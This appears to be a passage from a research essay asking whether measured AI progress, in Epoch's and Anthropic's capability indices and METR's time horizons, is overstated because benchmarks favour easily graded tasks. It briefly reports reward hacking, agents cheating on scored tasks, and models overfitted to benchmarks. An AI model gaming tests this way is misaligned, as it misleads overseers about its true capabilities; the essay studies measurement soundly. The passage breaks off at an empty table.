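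## Measured acceleration in Epoch's and Anthropic's indices

Findings about changes in the speed of progress are the most vulnerable to selecting benchmarks for ease of grading. A low steepness value can account for slower growth in a skill, but not for a change in growth rate that only some skills show. If coding speeds up and legal drafting doesn't, the index will be closer to the trend of whichever skill has more scores and steeper benchmarks.

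Acceleration is the only aspect of speed that these indices can measure. An index's slope depends on the choice of anchors, but rescaling the index multiplies the slopes before and after a break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If every skill doubles its pace, the ratio is 2, even if some skills started out slower than others. The ratio becomes misleading when skills accelerate by different factors.

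### The break of 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a procedure for detecting accelerations. It fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to the estimated capabilities of frontier models, and estimates the breakpoint's date from the data. The acceleration is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it, and it counts as detected if it passes a set threshold.

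The researchers first tried this on simulated models whose capability suddenly starts to grow two, four or eight times as fast, while new benchmarks get harder at a steady rate. With moderate noise, the procedure detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if all the models accelerated. Noise affected detection time the most: raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, whereas the size of the acceleration made little difference.

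They then simulated series with no acceleration. The procedure falsely detected one in 38% of them on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the observation window. Even if the procedure never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of a real acceleration by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. They recommend using the procedure to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

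These tests don't measure the effect of choosing benchmarks that are easy to grade, because every simulated benchmark draws on the same underlying capability. The researchers varied how many models accelerated but not how many skills did. A detector that raised no false alarms in these simulations could still indicate general acceleration when only mathematics and code had sped up.

On the real data, the procedure put a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 units a year before the break to 0.689 after it, a factor of 1.95. This is just under the paper's threshold of 2, so the detector did not flag an acceleration.

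Other analyses make a false alarm less likely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar 90% acceleration in April 2024, along with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight possible growth curves on four measures of progress, judging each curve by how well it predicted later results. Three had clearly accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. Two straight lines best described all three, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

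The three measures aren't independent. The ECI now includes METR's time horizons as a benchmark, and it shares FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME with the mathematics index. Their agreement is good evidence that progress sped up in programming and mathematics, where all three are concentrated.

### Reasoning models and checkable training

OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Developers trained reasoning models largely with verifiable rewards, on problems where a program could check the answer. Every model that advanced the frontier of the *Rosetta Stone* index after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

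The estimated break came about five months too early for this explanation, but the shape of the fit may be the reason. In the paper's estimates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 in June 2024, and o1-mini reached 2.16 that September. Even at the faster rate, that three-month gain would normally take half a year. Two lines that have to meet can't reproduce a sudden jump, so the fit starts the steeper line early. For example, if capability jumped by 0.15 units in September and then followed the faster trend, the two lines would cross 0.15/(0.689 − 0.352) ≈ 0.45 years before the jump, in April.

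Epoch's fourth measure, an index built from the unusual machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best, even though a program scores WeirdML too. Epoch suggests the trend may not have accelerated because models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

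If Epoch's explanation is right, progress on a checkable task accelerates only after developers train on similar tasks. Easy grading makes that training possible, but developers still choose which tasks to train on. The share of checkable tasks in an index is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the index accelerated.

### How far one fast group can move an index

Nobody has measured the acceleration of hard-to-grade skills over this period, so the following calculation is hypothetical. It scales checkable and hard-to-grade skills so that both improve by 0.352 units a year before the break. It then assumes that checkable skills speed up to 0.689 units a year while hard-to-grade skills stay at 0.352.

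In an average with 90% checkable tasks, the slope after the break is

0.9 × 0.689 + 0.1 × 0.352 = 0.655

which is 1.86 times the old slope. With 30% checkable tasks it is

0.3 × 0.689 + 0.7 × 0.352 = 0.453

or 1.29 times the old slope. The same models have therefore accelerated by 86% in one average and by 29% in the other.

A stitched index exaggerates the acceleration a little more because it gives the slower group a lower steepness, and therefore less weight. In a simplified version of the fit, with straight lines instead of logistic curves and two years of data on either side of the break, the ratios are about 1.89 and 1.37. So even a stitched index with exactly the right mix of tasks would overstate the acceleration.

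Correlations would give almost no warning of this: over those four years, the correlation between the two groups' skill levels is 0.99.

### What Anthropic's index contains

Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, called AECI, to judge whether AI is speeding up the company's research. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, Anthropic introduced AECI in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added its own benchmarks, according to the same site's page on Epoch AI. AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

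Outsiders therefore can't sort AECI's benchmarks by grader, though they can sort Epoch's. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), AECI tracks performance on verifiable tasks. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, was that the two indices differ because Anthropic's has more coding tasks and more agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch's.

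The result matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions. Overall capabilities must be progressing, or be about to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

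Anthropic's public judgements in 2026 stayed below that line. In its August risk report, the company described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judged that the new model's ability to speed up the company's research was in line with current trends. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's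 early-warning threshold.

### METR's estimate of 1.9

METR published a fuller investigation on 5 November 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

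METR's overall conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on these about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and added that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. Gradability selection distorts this claim little, because the index and the claim concern roughly the same kind of work. The distortion can be larger when someone applies the figure to "overall capabilities", as Anthropic's threshold requires. If we again suppose that progress outside checkable tasks has not sped up, an AECI acceleration of 1.9 would become 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.27 for a body of work that is 30% checkable.

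METR cautioned that the results may not reflect progress on broader, less-defined work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point about the report's evidence, much of which involves tasks with clear answers. According to EconoTimes, METR also said that models overfitted to benchmarks and unusually slow growth at Anthropic in the earlier period could have pushed its estimate up. Saturation is another difficulty, since more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks are too easy to measure its best models well.

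The acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the later growth is only a correction, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed.

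Anthropic's own figures had pointed to such a step. Its trend through Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview landed 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above the same line. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) later redrew the graph from METR's report with various trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well, but a jump alone did not. The 2024 data have the same problem, because with so few frontier models it is hard to tell a sudden gain from a lasting change of speed.

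### What caused it, and what Anthropic redacted

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it has no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. In informal polls on the company's Slack, some put the speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR gives these answers little weight because the staff hadn't thought about them for long. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025.

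Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, says Anthropic also redacted the reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

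The redacted evidence may be stronger than the evidence from AECI, and Mowshowitz reads METR as implying this. But it might not settle the matter, because METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Splitting Epoch's public index by developer shows that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. The industry's frontier did not double its pace a second time, to four times the original, as one might expect if the later break had a new cause. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning simply reached Anthropic later.

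METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this idea reasonably well. Its baseline begins in March 2024, almost exactly at Epoch's break, so the industry was already moving at the faster rate for most of the comparison period. AI could still have contributed a lot by helping Anthropic's researchers build the new training methods. The idea also rests on sparse, noisy data for each developer. If the idea is right, both breaks come from a kind of training that works best where answers are easy to check, which strengthens the case for gradability selection.

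Any overstatement in the figure grows when analysts use it to estimate how much AI helps researchers. Cotra assumes that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace through software alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or roughly 6 to 9 times. (Cotra allows a wider range of 4 to 9, and raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.) With the 1.29 from the worked example, the same steps give a labour speed-up of only 2.1 to 2.5 times. But the lower figure isn't necessarily right, because if researchers are aiming at checkable skills, progress on those skills may be the fairest measure of their output.

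### Testing whether the acceleration is general

A serious rival explanation is that progress accelerated across all skills, and benchmarks show it mainly in code and mathematics because those are the skills they mainly test. Better algorithms for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, should improve many skills at once, and practice at long reasoning on checkable problems may carry over to work that is hard to check. If hard-to-grade skills accelerated by the same factor, the measured 1.9 is right whatever mix of tasks the index contains.

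Current scores are consistent with both a general acceleration and one confined to checkable skills, because either would produce a sharp break in an index made mostly of checkable tasks. The rate of progress on hard-to-grade tasks should have nearly doubled too if the acceleration is general, but stayed the same if it is confined to checkable skills.

To test this, the same graders would have to mark work from models released before and after a break in the trend, using the same standard. GDPval, the expert-graded benchmark of professional tasks, was released in 2025, so its graders would have to mark work from older models to test the 2024 break.

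The study would not need many models. Suppose each side of the break has six models, released evenly over 18 months, with scores that typically fall 0.1 units from the trend. A change from 0.352 to 0.689 would then be about three standard errors. At the 220 hours of expert time per model estimated earlier for GDPval, twelve models would take about 2,640 hours, or $264,000 at $100 an hour. A large AI developer could afford that. If expert disagreement doubled the scatter, however, the study would be inconclusive.

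Epoch's method for building domain indices would suit the analysis because it keeps each benchmark's steepness the same before and after a break, so a difference in acceleration would show. The domain indices Epoch has built so far all cover fields with many checkable tasks.

Anthropic could provide a quicker test for the second break, without revealing much about how it trains its models, by sorting AECI's benchmarks by grader and publishing the acceleration for each group. Where AI models grade the work, the same model would have to grade both old and new results, since changing the grader could itself create a break. Separating the checkable tasks that resemble Anthropic's training problems from those that don't would also help. If progress sped up only on the tasks that resemble them, the cause would be what the company trains on, and an index could overstate general progress even if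 every task in it were checkable.

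## METR's time horizons, from machine-scored tasks to costlier ones

METR's time horizons can show whether one kind of skill grows more slowly than another, because they measure tasks in hours of human work. Epoch's and Anthropic's indexes can't, because the slope of a stitched index has no meaning on its own. An AI model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. If the horizon doubled every four months on easily graded tasks and every eight months on others, the difference would be directly visible. METR has made roughly this kind of comparison twice, between tidier and messier tasks in 2025 and between cheaper and costlier tasks in November 2026.

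### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks from three collections. They took 97 from HCAST, a set of problems in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and seven from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. They wrote the other 66 because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too weak to measure on anything that takes a person more than a few seconds. In one of these, which takes a person three seconds, the model picks out the shell script from four file names. The longer tasks among the 170 include writing a program that converts data files by working out the rules from examples, which takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.

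METR measures a task's length by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it under the same conditions as the AI agents. The length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so 30 minutes and two hours average to one hour. Failed attempts don't count, partly because people often gave up for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI, such as boredom. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

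AI agents then attempt each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%. An agent with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 should succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time, is about 12 minutes. The 80% horizons that METR measured were also four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

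METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In the 2025 paper, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Task length predicts difficulty only on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and gets mixed results on the rest. Something other than length affects whether it succeeds, so the rules for choosing tasks can raise or lower its horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) makes this dependence on task choice explicit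 by defining a horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, and METR's distribution contains tasks that a program can score.

### What automatic scoring leaves out

METR's method uses the scoring program to grade the agents' work and to determine which human attempts succeeded, and therefore how long the task is. A task without a scorer normally has no success rate or length.

METR had reasons besides easy scoring to focus on software, as Rein explained on AXRP, but it could still have chosen more software tasks that need human judgement.

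According to Kwa and colleagues, automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for sensible value judgements. They also list other ways the tasks differ from real work. No task involves coordinating or competing with other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Very few tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because successful human attempts at such tasks would cost more to collect, so grading was not the only expense that shaped the suite.

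One experiment in the paper used human graders instead of automatic scoring. The team took five recent issues from one of METR's code repositories, without checking whether a program could score them. The repository's maintainers marked each solution from 0 (needs fundamental rework) to 1 (acceptable as is). Different maintainers' marks correlated at 88% to 91%, while contractors' marks correlated at only 50% to 60%.

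The AI models did about as well as their results on the main suite predicted when an issue's length was measured by the time a contractor needed. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The issue that was simplest for maintainers required writing comments in ten files. It took maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor 93, and the models never fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. Their failure is less surprising given that the issue was an hour and a half of work for anyone new to the code. Five issues are too few to detect even a fairly large drop in performance on hand-graded work.

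The experiment also allows a rough estimate of how long hand marking would take. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes per attempt, and contractors took eight. METR's later suite has 228 tasks, each run six times, for a total of nearly 1,400 attempts per AI model. At those speeds, marking them all would take maintainers about 80 hours or contractors about 180, less than the 220 hours estimated earlier for GDPval. The real figure would probably be higher, since a long project takes more time to review than a small repair. METR's staff already review runs flagged for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without properly doing the task.

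Automatic scoring could affect the trend in time horizons as well as their level. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that METR's tasks come from a domain where reinforcement learning works best. METR says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it, but a gap at one date doesn't show that progress is slower on work judged by people.

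### Messier tasks, other benchmarks and other domains

Kwa and colleagues checked whether progress differed between messier and tidier tasks in their own suite. They rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation is novel, resources are limited or the environment changes. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but performance improved at a similar rate in both groups, and they found no sign of a plateau in the messier one.

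This suggests that messiness lowers performance without changing the rate of improvement. If messiness cut every horizon to a quarter, progress on messy tasks would always be two doublings behind, a constant delay of 14 months if horizons double every seven months.

An error in the doubling time can change a forecast much more than a proportionally equal error in the horizon. The paper gives an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which means AI reaches a horizon of one working month in 4.8 years. The forecast grows by 0.6 years if o1's true horizon is half as long, but by 4.8 years if the true doubling time is twice as long.

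However, the messiness test can't isolate the effect of grading. Kwa and colleagues included automatic scoring among the properties they rated, but every task is scored automatically, so this property can't explain differences between tasks. The tasks also cover only the less messy half of the scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8.

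Comparing tasks over a narrow range of messiness scores can miss a large effect of messiness on doubling time. Suppose the doubling time is 207 days for tasks with a score of 2, and each additional point adds 5% of that. Tasks with a score of 5 would then have a doubling time of 238 days, still inside the interval METR reported for the whole suite. For real work with a score of 12, it would be about 310 days. A comparison of the first two groups could easily find similar trends even though progress on the third is much slower.

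The suite does capture one difficulty of hard-to-grade work, which is that the agent may not know whether it is right. Kwa and colleagues read the transcripts and found that models struggled without unit tests or other easy ways to check their solutions. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to guess a hidden function while limiting how often it tested its guesses. A program can mark the final answer instantly, but the agent gets little feedback until then. A checkable task can therefore demand judgement under uncertainty, and training with verifiable rewards can still improve performance on it.

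Task messiness leaves much of the unevenness unexplained. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post, used METR's transcripts to test several hypotheses about why agents are much stronger at some tasks than others. It found little or no support for any of them, which its author attributes mostly to limits in the data and method.

Benchmarks can show different trends for reasons unrelated to grading. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024, even though programs score both. They suspect the difference comes from the human completion times. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. They underestimated most on the easiest problems, which makes weak models' horizons too short and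 the trend too steep.

METR later extended the comparison to other domains and found similar exponential trends, which is evidence that rapid growth isn't peculiar to software. The horizons themselves differed, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The comparison would also be evidence about how ease of grading affects the trends if some of those domains were hard to grade, but researchers can calculate a horizon only where AI models have already been scored on tasks of known length.

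### A larger suite under the same rule

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, enlarging the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR generally changed or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. These repairs make the scores more trustworthy, but removing such tasks also favours work for which a reliable scoring program is easy to write.

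The new suite gave a faster trend for recent models, even though a program still scored every task:

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR reused the old estimates for models from before 2023. In the second row, the doubling time falls by about a fifth. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. If the mix of tasks can change the doubling time this much with no change in grading, a modest difference between easy-to-grade and hard-to-grade tasks would be hard to attribute to grading.

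Nguyen and Fithian found another way the choice of tasks shapes the trend. Using the 228 tasks and results from 26 AI models, they estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take 2 minutes and those that take 30, but outside that range it rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

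GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, about an hour. Models released between them crossed the flat stretch, so their horizons may have grown faster than their underlying ability. Instructions may be part of the reason. In recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, METR's human testers spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

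For long tasks, the main weakness is that many human times are guesses. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting at least eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded at so much of the suite that the remaining tasks gave little indication of its limit. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

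Errors in human completion times seem to affect the level of METR's time horizons much more than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed attempts and uncertain human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, who finish faster. If so, those tasks would look too short and the measured trend would be too slow.

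### Cheaper and costlier tasks

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons double every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9. At this rate horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling rate. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

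Kinniment and colleagues also compared cheaper tasks with costlier ones. Agents did somewhat worse on costlier tasks of the same length, but the doubling times were similar. Giving costlier tasks their proper weight would therefore lower measured capability but hardly change how fast it grows.

How much we can infer from this about gradability depends on why the tasks are costly. For very long tasks, human attempts may be the largest expense. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, considers a set of 50 new 32-hour tasks. Two human attempts at each would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At HCAST's rates of $75 to $250 an hour including bonuses, pay alone would be $240,000 to $800,000. Failed attempts would add to this, because only successful ones count towards a task's length.

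Comparing tasks of the same length removes much of that difference, since people need about the same number of paid hours for each. The main costs that could still differ are building the task, running it and marking the result. Running costs can be substantial. RE-Bench's seven tasks took about 2,000 hours on H100s, Nvidia's AI chips, in the original study. If the costlier tasks are expensive because of marking, their similar doubling time is direct evidence that choosing tasks that are easy to grade hasn't biased the slope much. If they are expensive because of computing power, the finding suggests that leaving out tasks that are expensive to run hasn't distorted the trend much.

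Either way, the comparison is probably imprecise. The interval for the whole suite's doubling time is 2.1 to 4.9 months, or 2.4 to 5.7 doublings a year, which is roughly 1.6 either side of the central rate of 3.3. If most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, splitting them into two equal groups would double the margin of error for the difference between the groups to about 3.3 doublings a year, as large as the growth rate itself.

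This rough margin is wide enough to hide an important difference. If the time horizon on costlier tasks still doubled every seven months, it would double about 1.7 times a year, only 1.6 fewer than the suite's central rate. The true margin may be narrower because METR tests the same AI models on both groups of tasks, so some chance variation cancels out.

Still, the similar doubling times are some evidence that the disputed acceleration isn't limited to the tasks that are easiest to grade. The original suite showed similar trends on tidier and messier tasks when horizons doubled every seven months, and the new one shows similar trends on cheaper and costlier tasks at 3.6 months. If progress had sped up only on the easiest tasks to grade, we would expect slower progress on the costlier ones, at least if grading is a large part of their cost. The two comparisons divide the tasks differently,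 so they can't show how much progress accelerated on either kind.

### Tasks that require judgement

The November update also tested agents on work that a program alone can't score. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents are improving on the tasks that are hardest to verify, but still show worse judgement than experts where feedback is slow or unclear.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of the tasks. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

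The evaluation-design task is close to the work METR wants to forecast. METR's researchers build evaluations themselves, so they can notice faults that a fixed test would miss. But a count of zero useful designs is weak evidence about the speed of progress. The true success rate could be as high as 26% after ten failures in ten attempts, and as high as 6% even after 50 failures in 50. If newer models produce better designs that still aren't useful, the count will stay at zero, although detailed quality scores might show the improvement.

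Testing how well models score philosophical arguments raises a different problem, because somebody has to decide what the right scores are. The judgement needed to make this answer key is expensive, but a program can then compare a model's scores with the key at almost no cost. If the key consists of experts' opinions, a model will lose points for disagreeing with them even when it has good reasons. This matters more as models approach the level at which experts disagree among themselves.

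Neither result gives a growth rate to compare with a doubling time of 3.6 months. To get one, METR would need a fixed standard of success, such as whether its researchers would use an evaluation, and a measure of how long people take to meet it. It would then need to grade models from different years on tasks of different lengths, all by that standard. Expert graders could do this for evaluation design. It would be much harder for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

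The similar doubling times narrow the range of possible error. Suppose 30% of relevant work is easy to grade, 40% is hard to grade, and nobody can grade the remaining 30% in time to measure a trend. If the first two groups both gain 3.3 doublings a year, any error in the average rate must come from the third. If AI improved half as fast on that third group, the measured rate would be about 18% too high, and if it didn't improve there at all, 43% too high. The error could be larger if the ungradable share is larger, and we can't estimate that share from the time-horizon data.

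METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, because most work involves other people and has results that no program can score. But Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share METR's graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, which would require the trend to hold far outside METR's tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. The horizons also differ in growth rate. Naam finds that the gap is growing because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than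 the extrapolation predicts.

That would be a difference in slope, which the comparison of cheaper and costlier tasks didn't find. But the evidence for it is fairly weak. Naam's benchmark figures are estimates converted from ECI scores, so they combine errors in two scales, and four months is only slightly longer than one doubling time. The internal tasks may also have changed, since researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

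## Automatic scores compared with human judgement of real work

Naam compares two different collections of tasks, so the gap could come from the tasks, the tools or the definition of success. Grading the same work both automatically and by human judgement is a much stricter test. If an automatic grader passes code that the project's maintainers reject, the difference has to come from the grading. METR has done this twice with software, and the second time it tested enough AI models to provide some evidence about a trend.

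### The same code, graded twice

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects with strict standards, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt them and ran the tests the developers had written for their own solutions. Its staff then read 15 of the agent's patches (sets of code changes) and asked whether the projects' maintainers could merge each one into the official code without substantial extra work.

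The agent passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 points). None of the 15 patches was ready to merge. Four had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one didn't correctly do what the task asked. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four, a third of the time the original developers took for a whole task.

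The 38% pass rate is about what the agent's one-hour time horizon would predict, so the tasks weren't unusually hard. But four passing patches are a very small sample. If maintainers would merge half of such patches, all four would still be rejected one time in sixteen. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects, and they knew an AI had written the code.

METR fixed most of these problems in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models released between June 2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

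The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted it or requested changes and explained why. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which removed the most common fault found in the earlier study and made the comparison more favourable to the models.

For the main analysis, maintainers saw only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected. This would undercount good patches if the tests often rejected them, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found for some problems. METR therefore had maintainers review failed patches for 27 of the problems, and they found a valid patch for only one. METR got similar results after correcting for that error rate.

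Maintainers' decisions are also partly a matter of taste. To measure how much, METR included 47 of the original human-written patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets a normalised score of 50%. With 47 patches, sampling error alone gives the 68% a range of about 55% to 81%, so that model's normalised score could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty.

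After normalisation, test scores were on average 24.2 points higher than maintainers' acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem. METR found a similar gap when it counted any patch that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so objections to minor details don't fully explain it.

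The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise their work. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. For these reasons, METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

### Whether the gap is widening

By the slope formula, a constant 24-point gap would leave the rate of improvement correct, so only a widening gap could make the trend in test scores too steep. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening. Maintainers' acceptance rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores did, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could plausibly be zero. It also varied a great deal between analyses:

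| Analysis | Test score minus acceptance rate, in points | Difference in yearly gain, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
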